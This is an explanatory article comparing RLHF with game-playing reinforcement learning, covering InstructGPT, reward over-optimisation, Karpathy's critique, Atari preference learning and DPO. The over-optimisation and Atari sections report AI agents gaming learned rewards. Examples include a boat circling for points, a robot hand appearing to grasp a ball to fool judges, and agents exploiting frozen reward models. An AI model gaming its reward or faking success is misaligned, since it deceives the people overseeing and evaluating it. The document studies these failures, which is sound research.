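In the paper's best-known result, people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from users whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, a figure people sometimes mistakenly attach to the previous result. It fell to 71% when OpenAI gave GPT-3 some examples of good answers before each prompt.

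Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. This comparison is a better guide to how much the reward model and RL contributed than the comparisons with GPT-3, because both models had learned from the contractors' written answers and GPT-3 had not. The last two steps therefore made a substantial difference on top of imitation, at least in the judges' view.

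Many of those judges had also supplied the training data, which is a reason to doubt the result. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the second group of contractors, who had supplied none of that data, and got similar results. They also worried that the test was unfair to GPT-3, because users had written the prompts for an instruction-following model. But InstructGPT did about as well on prompts that users had written for GPT-3.

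People can prefer a model's answers without those answers being more accurate. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Yet the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the small model in the famous comparison, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on a test of truthfulness. The largest InstructGPT also sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model would have learned from the rankings to score hedged answers higher, and training the policy on those scores would have made it hedge more.

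The RL stage for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining. In the published version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues put the RL stage at 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. These figures leave out the contractors' time.

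OpenAI's results were hard for outsiders to check, partly because small details of an RL program can determine whether training works. Huang and colleagues therefore rebuilt OpenAI's older and simpler summarising project, which used the same three steps. They trained open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 117,000 human-written summaries of Reddit posts and about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. Their two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The comparison used GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, instead of human judges, so the result is better evidence that others can make the training work than that people would prefer the summaries.

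## Which differences between the two methods matter

Only the source of the reward defines the distinction between game-playing RL and RLHF. Every other difference in this table has a well-known exception.

| Feature | Usual in game-playing RL | Usual in RLHF for language models | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Rules or game program | People's judgements, through a reward model | None, by definition |
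| Algorithm | Policy gradient, Q-learning or PPO | PPO, REINFORCE variants or GRPO | PPO trained both OpenAI Five and InstructGPT |
| Environment | A game that changes with every move | A prompt and the model's own text | Christiano and colleagues used RLHF on Atari games |
| Length of an episode | Many moves | One answer | The Atari agents made many moves |
| Starting point | Random weights | A pretrained model | AlphaGo's self-play network began as a copy of its imitation network |
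| Search | Common in board games | None | DQN and OpenAI Five used none |
| KL penalty | None | A small one | OpenAI also tried training InstructGPT without one |

The other features still matter to people who build these systems. Lambert compares standard RL with RLHF on many of the same points and concludes that RLHF is very distinct from traditional RL in practice. Some of the features also explain others. A language model already has skills from pretraining that RL could damage, so developers use a KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, so it had no earlier skills to preserve.

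But a developer can change any of these features without changing where the reward comes from. For example, the usual GRPO formula includes a KL penalty even when it is used to train on checked answers, which needs no human preferences. People can also be part of the environment without supplying the reward. If a Go program learned by playing against human opponents, they would affect what it learned, but its reward would still be the result of each game.

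### One action or hundreds

Whether RLHF involves a sequence of decisions, as a game does, depends on which of two formal descriptions of it you use. People sometimes say it doesn't, because the model receives a prompt, gives one answer and gets one score.

In one description of RLHF, the whole answer is a single action. The state is the prompt x, the action is the complete answer y, and the episode ends when the reward r(x, y) arrives. This is called a "contextual bandit", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. The player picks an arm and gets a payout, and the choice has no effect on the next round. The prompt is the context, and each possible answer is an arm. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible answers of 200 tokens.

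The other description treats each token as an action, so a 200-token answer takes 200 decisions. The state is the text so far, and each decision adds one token to it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens, because nothing else affects the next state. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) uses both descriptions in one passage, first defining the problem token by token and then calling the full sequence the action.

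The two descriptions are compatible because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the basic policy gradient gives

r · ∂ log π(y | x) / ∂θ = r · ∂ log π(y₁ | x) / ∂θ + r · ∂ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) / ∂θ + …

Treating a whole response as one large action changes the weights in exactly the same way as treating each token as a separate action and multiplying every token's update by the same reward.

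When the algorithm gives tokens different amounts of credit, as PPO did in InstructGPT, describing the whole answer as one action leaves out those differences. Suppose an answer naming the president in 2006 earns a reward of 1, and the value model predicted 0.4 just before the token "Bush" and 0.95 just before the final full stop. In the simplest version of the calculation, the advantage is 0.6 for the name and 0.05 for the full stop.

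RLHF can also involve a more obvious sequence of decisions. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that in control tasks, such as moving a robot, researchers usually assume that the score for a whole attempt is the sum of the scores for its steps. The reward model can then give high scores to actions that often occur in the attempts people prefer, instead of putting all the reward at the end. Lambert writes that developers can also treat a conversation with several turns as a longer episode.

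In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make a more thorough case that language-model training lacks the structure of ordinary RL. They examine GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1 on problems with checkable answers. They object that its states are just lists of past actions and that it spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens. They show that under those assumptions, GRPO closely resembles a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model writes answers, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This simpler method performed about as well as GRPO on school mathematics problems and number puzzles.

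The result is useful to anyone choosing a training method, but it doesn't distinguish RLHF from game-playing RL. R1's reward on those problems came from a checking program, not from people. Much of the objection would also apply to AlphaGo. In Go, the moves so far determine the position, and AlphaGo's first pass of self-play training multiplied the update for every move in a game by that game's result. Go differs from a single answer in having an opponent, whose replies the policy doesn't choose.

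### Over-optimisation

Winning is the goal itself in Go, so a program that wins more games against strong opponents has become better at Go. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model's score is only an estimate of what people prefer, so training can raise the score without improving the answers. If training continues for too long, the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

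Random error in the reward model explains part of the problem. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error both follow normal distributions with an average of 0 and the same spread. Answers that score 2 then have an average true quality of only 1, because high-scoring answers tend to have positive errors. But average quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error can't explain why answers get worse.

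The reward model's scores become less accurate when the policy writes answers unlike the ones the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then make its answers much longer than people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) say they saw this happen in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup.

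Collecting enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside 10% for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they used PPO to train a policy to raise its score from a smaller model, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

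The small model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that this formula fitted the gold score R:

R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 1.5 when d is about 7.4, and is back to zero when d reaches about 20. Everything the policy learned from the reward model has then gone to waste, by the gold model's standard.

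Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall without RL. In "best-of-n" sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so no weights change. The formula there was

R = d(α − βd)

The researchers chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it still predicted accurately when they tested it with n up to 60,000. Over-optimisation therefore comes from selecting strongly for an imperfect score, with or without RL.

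Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty only made training settle earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Settling earlier helps if a run would otherwise go past the peak, so the result can be consistent with InstructGPT, where people preferred models trained with a small penalty.

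The gold model is the main weakness of the study. It resembled the models it was checking, so they may have shared mistakes that the experiment couldn't reveal. Using it also left out the possibility that human judges are wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that perfectly predicted those people's judgements would still have rewarded the trick.

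Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar decline. By their formula, k rounds of retraining over the same total distance add βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

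Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They treat training as picking the best of many answers whose quality follows a normal distribution, using only a limited number of comparisons. The improvement over the starting policy then can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

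Here σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons therefore gains nothing from letting the policy move further once K exceeds the second term, and risks over-optimising. The bound explains why the gold score at first rises with √K and then stops rising, but not why it falls.

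Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. √log M increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. A curve in log M fit almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained noise, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for that exact formula. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human judgements. They also selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, rather than training a policy.

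A game's own score can also mislead training when it rewards something other than the goal. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored more points than human players did, without finishing the race. The reward involved no human judgement, so this was ordinary game-playing RL. Rewarding an agent for winning at Go avoids this problem because winning is the goal.

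### Karpathy's "just barely RL"

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that RLHF hardly counts as RL because learning from people's preferences is so much weaker than learning from wins. In his post, *RLHF is just barely RL*, he imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would choose the Go position they liked better from each pair. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate this "vibe check", and RL would train the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

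Karpathy says this would fail because people's impressions of a position are not the same as winning. Worse, RL would soon find positions that were unlike any in the comparisons and got high scores by accident. He says the same happens with language models, which may start answering prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score it highly. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but the policy will find others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

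Gao and colleagues' results support the claim that training against a reward model eventually does harm. They also show that when the harm begins depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of data, so there is no fixed number of training steps that is safe in every case.

His comparison with AlphaGo leaves out that the real AlphaGo programs also relied on learned estimates of how good a position was. AlphaGo Zero's search could have favoured positions that its network overrated, but every self-play game ended in a win or a loss, and training used those results to correct the network. The imagined AlphaGo would have no such correction unless people kept judging new positions.

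Karpathy thinks RLHF is useful because people can often judge work they couldn't produce themselves. He says most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of several.

He calls RLHF barely RL in his title, but in the post he says it is not RL at all. That stronger claim is wrong by the standard definition of RL, because RLHF has a policy, actions, rewards and an algorithm that changes the policy to increase reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss, since the policy learns from its own outputs and the rewards they receive.

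The definition doesn't require the reward to match what the designer wants, either. OpenAI Five's reward included events that only tended to lead to victory, and the boat's points were a bad measure of racing. Karpathy's argument works better as a claim about how far training can usefully go, and on that point he is largely right.

Karpathy wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual" RL on a language model in an open domain and at scale, because it was hard to find an objective reward for tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke. Reasoning models have since partly changed this. DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning problems with checkable answers "until convergence", as Lambert puts it, whereas Karpathy had expected RLHF to last a few thousand steps at most. But a program still can't check whether a joke is funny, and R1's final round of training used reward models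 for general preferences.

Karpathy has since become more doubtful about RL for language models, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*. He sees more promise in building varied environments where models can make decisions and find out how well those decisions work. By the standard in his 2024 post, R1's training on checked answers would be much closer to real RL than RLHF is. Samineni and colleagues call that training RL in name only, although they agree that its reward came from a checking program.

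## Human preferences in games, and games in the training of language models

Karpathy imagined an AlphaGo trained on people's impressions of Go positions. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, researchers used RLHF in much that way to train agents for simpler games. Others have since used game-playing RL to train language models on the results of games.

### Atari games without the score

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and on the seven Atari games that DQN had learned from their scores. Unlike DQN, these agents couldn't see the score, because the researchers covered that part of the screen with a black block. They did the same to the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also hid the ends of games, since a signal that the agent had died would help show what to avoid.

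The judges were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For the Atari tasks, they played the game themselves for five minutes. They then watched pairs of clips of the agent's play, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't tell. A typical choice took 3 to 5 seconds.

A reward model assigned a number to each moment of play. The researchers added up these numbers over each clip and used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the totals to the contractors' choices. They assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. An RL algorithm trained the agent to raise the predicted reward. Meanwhile, the contractors kept judging new clips, and the researchers trained the reward model on those choices too.

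The contractors made about 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game and 700 for most of the robotics tasks. Each Atari comparison used two 25-step clips, so the contractors judged at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. The reward model scored the rest. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

This was RLHF, since the reward came from people's judgements of the agent's own play. But many of the paper's results come from runs in which a program made the choices, always picking the clip that had earned more points. The reward in those runs ultimately came from the game's score, so they weren't RLHF in the narrow sense, even though the rest of the training was the same. The program made it easy to repeat an experiment several times, whereas the researchers ran each task only once with human judges.

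With 700 comparisons, the robotics agents did nearly as well as agents trained by RL on the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a walking robot called Ant, for which human choices were more useful, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

The Atari results were more mixed. Agents trained on the program's choices matched or came close to agents trained by RL on the true score at BeamRider and Pong, approached them more slowly at Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never matched them at Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on human choices usually did as well as those trained on the program's choices, or slightly worse. At Q\*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

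In Enduro, the agent trained on the contractors' preferences outperformed the one trained on the game's score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so RL on the score had little to learn from. The contractors, however, tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking.

The method is most useful when there is no score to learn from. The researchers taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars, although the usual aim is to pass them.

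In announcing the work, DeepMind (2017) wrote that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert is sometimes enough, and gave the backflip as an example of what the system could learn. However, according to the paper, the researchers judged the backflip clips themselves.

### Demonstrations and a frozen reward model

People can't express a preference for something the agent never does. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that starts by acting at random almost never reaches anything worth rewarding, so there are few useful clips to compare. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by first having the agent imitate an expert, a game tester who recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent then trained with a form of Q-learning on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons.

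In some runs, the researchers also created comparisons automatically by pairing a clip of the agent's early play with a clip of the expert's and labelling the expert's as better. These labels used human data, but nobody judged the clips.

Agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences beat those trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, and in eight, all except Private Eye, according to its results section. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress at Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

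The table gives average game scores for the expert, agents trained on the learned reward, and agents trained on the true score. Both kinds of agent had the demonstrations. The reward models here learned from a program's choices and the automatic labels.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
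| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true score only at Pong and Private Eye, but they had much less feedback. The comparisons covered less than 1% of their steps, while the other agents received the true score at every step. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play at Pong and Enduro, though the human standard at Pong was not high, since their expert lost by an average of eight points.

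They also ran the method with human judges. The judges did better than the program only at Beamrider, and clearly worse at Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Some of their choices were mistakes, but others taught the agent a different goal. At Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did best by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. At Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive.

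The clearest evidence of agents exploiting a learned reward came from a separate test, in which the researchers took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but the game did not. Their predicted reward kept rising while their true score fell sharply.

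Human error probably didn't cause the problem, since these reward models seem to have learned from the program's choices. The problem went away when judging continued during training, because the judge could mark down a new trick once the agent began using it often. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in Pong. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

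### Following instructions in a simulated house

RLHF has also trained agents for an environment that has no score. In DeepMind's Playhouse, a 3D house built with a game engine, one player types requests, such as to put a tissue roll in the bathtub or to say what colour a chest is, and another carries them out. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned the second role by imitating people. The paper leaves training on rewards for later work, so that version of the agent was not an RLHF system.

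The imitation agent's successor was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) had people give the imitation agent tasks in five-minute sessions. Other people watched recordings and marked moments when the agent made progress on a task or made a mistake. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 sessions, or about 14 per session. Some sessions showed a person doing the tasks or taking over from the agent, so not every mark was a judgement of the agent's own behaviour.

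The researchers chose marks over comparisons because two sessions might have nothing in common. It is hard to say whether building a tower in one room went better than answering a question in another. Instead, they compared moments within one session. If a rater put a positive mark between two moments, the reward model learned to give the later one a higher "utility" U, and after a negative mark a lower one. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again:

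P(later moment preferred) = σ(U_later − U_earlier)

The reward at each step was the change in utility, U. Suppose U rises from 0.2 to 1.0 when the agent picks up the tissue roll and falls to 0.4 when it drops the roll. The rewards, +0.8 and −0.6, add up to the overall change of +0.2. An agent that repeatedly picked up and dropped the roll would gain little if each drop lowered U about as much as the pick-up had raised it. The boat in CoastRunners could keep circling to collect points because nothing took them away.

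RL needs far more practice than people could supervise live, so the researchers replayed recorded requests and let the agent respond differently each time. This was a poor way to practise conversation, because the recorded person couldn't answer if the agent asked, for example, which ball to fetch. The agent also kept imitating people throughout RL.

In live tests, people judged the new agent successful 89% of the time, which was 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). It was significantly more successful than the agent trained by imitation alone, and succeeded about twice as often on an automatic test of placing one object next to another. It also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters, so a larger model would not easily have provided the same improvement.

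Abramson and colleagues also trained agents with RL on rewards that a program computed for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up. The program's tasks were also much narrower, so the source of the reward wasn't the only difference.

In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the cycle for requests to build a tower, collecting 55,000 sessions in the first round and 66,000 in the second. The agent improved each time, and after the second round it scored higher than people on these requests.

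### Live feedback before deep learning

People trained game-playing agents on human judgements before any of this work. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed a method in which a person watches an agent act and sends it positive or negative signals. People used it to teach an agent Tetris. The trainer instructions published with Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe about 10 minutes of practice followed by a 15-minute experiment.

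In TAMER, a model learns to predict the reward a human trainer would give each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike most RL algorithms, TAMER doesn't add up later rewards, so it effectively relies on the trainer to consider an action's later effects. The reward comes from people, as in RLHF, but this way of choosing actions is closer to supervised learning than to the RL that trained the Atari agents.

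*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) treats live signals and preferences between clips as separate kinds of guidance. It also describes Deep TAMER, a 2018 version of TAMER that uses a deep neural network, whose agent came to play better than the people who had trained it. Live signals require someone to watch the agent as it learns, which is practical for a quarter of an hour of Tetris but not for the thousands of hours of play that Atari agents need.

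### Language models that learn by playing

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a negotiation game. It mainly tested whether this practice made the models better at mathematics and other reasoning, whereas the team behind Cicero wanted a system that played Diplomacy well.

One model plays both sides. On each turn it reads a text description of the game, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move, which a program extracts and plays. At the end of the game, the program gives the winning side +1 and the losing side −1, or each side 0 for a draw. Training uses REINFORCE, much as AlphaGo's self-play stage did, and adjusts the probabilities of all the text the model wrote during the game, including its reasoning.

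One side of a game may have a better chance of winning, so Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each side. Suppose the model averages +0.3 when it moves first and −0.3 when it moves second. A win then counts as 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 for the first player and 1 + 0.3 = +1.3 for the second. Without separate baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its move, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

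The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Self-play on all three games raised its average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised it to 43.4%. None of the training questions came from these tests or resembled them.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model. Its average rose to 39.7%, about half the improvement that self-play gave. Training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also helped less. The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%, and Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

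The researchers attribute the improvement to habits of thought that are useful in both games and mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of the games they examined and 71% of the mathematics answers. Calculating expected values, which is useful in poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the answers. Another language model counted how often the habits appeared, and the figures don't show that the habits caused the better results.

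The benefit was much smaller for models that had already had more training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 went from 60.4% to 61.8%. Part of the improvement in Qwen3-4B-Base may therefore have come from skills that ordinary fine-tuning would also have taught it. In games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model also did only slightly better than an instruction-tuned model, winning an average of 59.5% across six kinds of game compared with 57.6%.

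In the SPIRAL paper, Liu and colleagues cite a similar 2025 project, ViGaL, in which RL on visual games improved a model's mathematical reasoning without any mathematics in the training.

SPIRAL describes self-play as removing the need for human supervision. As with AlphaGo Zero, that is true of the reward but not of everything else, since the researchers picked each game to exercise a particular skill and the models had already learned from a great deal of text. SPIRAL applies game-playing RL to a language model, and its reward comes from the rules of the games. This does not show whether Meta had earlier trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLHF.

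## Deciding the borderline cases

Many methods that people call RLHF have only some of its parts. Most cases depend on whether the model learns from rewards for answers it writes during training, and whether those rewards come from people's judgements.

### Imitating the best answers

In the simplest borderline case, a model writes answers to prompts, people rate the answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the highest-rated ones, as OpenAI reportedly did for text-davinci-002. People's judgements clearly shape the result, but it is less clear whether this is reinforcement learning.

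The case for calling fine-tuning on kept answers RL is stronger than it may seem. Suppose each answer the developer keeps gets a reward of 1 and each discarded answer gets 0. The policy gradient for a kept answer is then the same as the imitation gradient, and for a discarded answer it is zero. So if the model wrote the answers with its current weights, a step of fine-tuning on the kept ones is also a policy gradient step.

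In RL, the model writes new answers after an update and receives new rewards for them. With a fixed set of rated answers, the model keeps imitating text that an earlier version wrote, and if it develops a fault during training, nobody rates the new answers that show it. One pass over a fixed set is therefore better described as supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on preferred answers may also work less well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on the summary people preferred from each pair. Its summaries were not significantly better than those of the SFT model it started from. However, keeping the better of two summaries is a weak filter, because both may be bad.

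Rejection sampling uses a reward model to select answers, so the developer can choose from many more of them. Of the four answers in the GRPO example, which scored 1.0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the developer would keep only the first and train the model to imitate it. Unlike GRPO, this does not train the model to make the last two less likely.

Best-of-n sampling has to generate several answers and pick one every time a user asks something. Rafailov and colleagues found that its results stopped improving at about 128 answers per question in their dialogue test, which is far too many to generate for every user. Rejection sampling generates the extra answers once, during training.

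A developer can also repeat rejection sampling, using the improved model to write the next batch of answers. AlphaGo Zero's network learned in a similar way, by imitating the moves its own search picked, and few people would deny that this was RL. Repeated rejection sampling can therefore reasonably be called RL, and also RLHF if the reward model learned from people's choices. No particular number of rounds makes it RL, so an accurate account includes how many were used.

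### How DPO gets rid of the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) begins with the same objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to compute, so developers can't use the formula directly to produce the best policy.

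Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Leaving out the x for brevity,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π\*(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π\*(B) / π_ref(B)])

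The reward no longer appears. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to people's choices, using the loss that would otherwise train a reward model. If people preferred A, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π(B) / π_ref(B)])

Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 10% and B 20%, and β is 0.5. The policy starts equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Each update makes A more likely and B less likely, with a weight of 0.5.

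Later in training, the policy gives A 30% and B 6.7%. The logarithms are 1.10 and −1.10. Their difference times β is 1.10, σ(1.10) is 0.75, and the loss has fallen to 0.29. The weight on the update has also fallen, to 0.25, because the policy has already moved the right way on this pair. If it had moved equally far the wrong way, the weight would be 0.75.

If labellers choose A 75% of the time, the policy has now reached its target, because the updates from labellers who chose A and those who chose B cancel out on average. RLHF has the same target. A 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10, and the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(1.10/0.5), which is 9. The odds rise from 1:2 to 9:2, the same ratio as 30% to 6.7%. This is why Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as solving the same problem as RLHF.

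The two methods pursue the same objective in different ways. In standard DPO, the developer collects pairs of answers beforehand and the policy learns to classify them. The policy writes no new answers during training, so there are none to score. Rafailov and colleagues themselves call the method "RL-free", but Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it "offline RL" in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a term for learning from stored records of actions and how good they were. That label is defensible because DPO pursues an RL objective, but it drops the requirement that the model learn from its own new attempts.

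Training on fixed pairs can also shift probability to answers outside those pairs. In the example, a policy that gave A 5%, B 1.1% and other answers 94% would have the same loss of 0.29, even though the preferred answer would be half as likely as at the start. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an extreme case with three possible answers, one of which the reference model never produces. A policy that gives that answer 90% of the time can minimise DPO's loss, but it can't be optimal under PPO because its KL penalty would be infinite.

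Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods share a target only if the best RLHF policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. If B started out 20 times as likely as A in the example, multiplying A's odds over B by 9 would still leave B more than twice as likely.

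But the derivation doesn't seem to need that condition. With ideal data, DPO would also multiply the odds by 9 and leave B ahead. Yang and colleagues' condition therefore seems to show when the shared target is bad, rather than when the targets differ. They also point out that DPO's updates weaken as the policy moves away from the reference model, even while the policy still prefers the wrong answer, which is a real concern for training in practice.

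### Comparing DPO with PPO

Direct comparisons between DPO and PPO have mostly found small differences. Rafailov and colleagues used both methods to train a 6-billion-parameter model on people's comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

Ivison and colleagues found more favourable results for PPO. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on the same five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Better preference data mattered more, improving some scores by up to 8 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of this research, recommends PPO when preference data are limited and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost.

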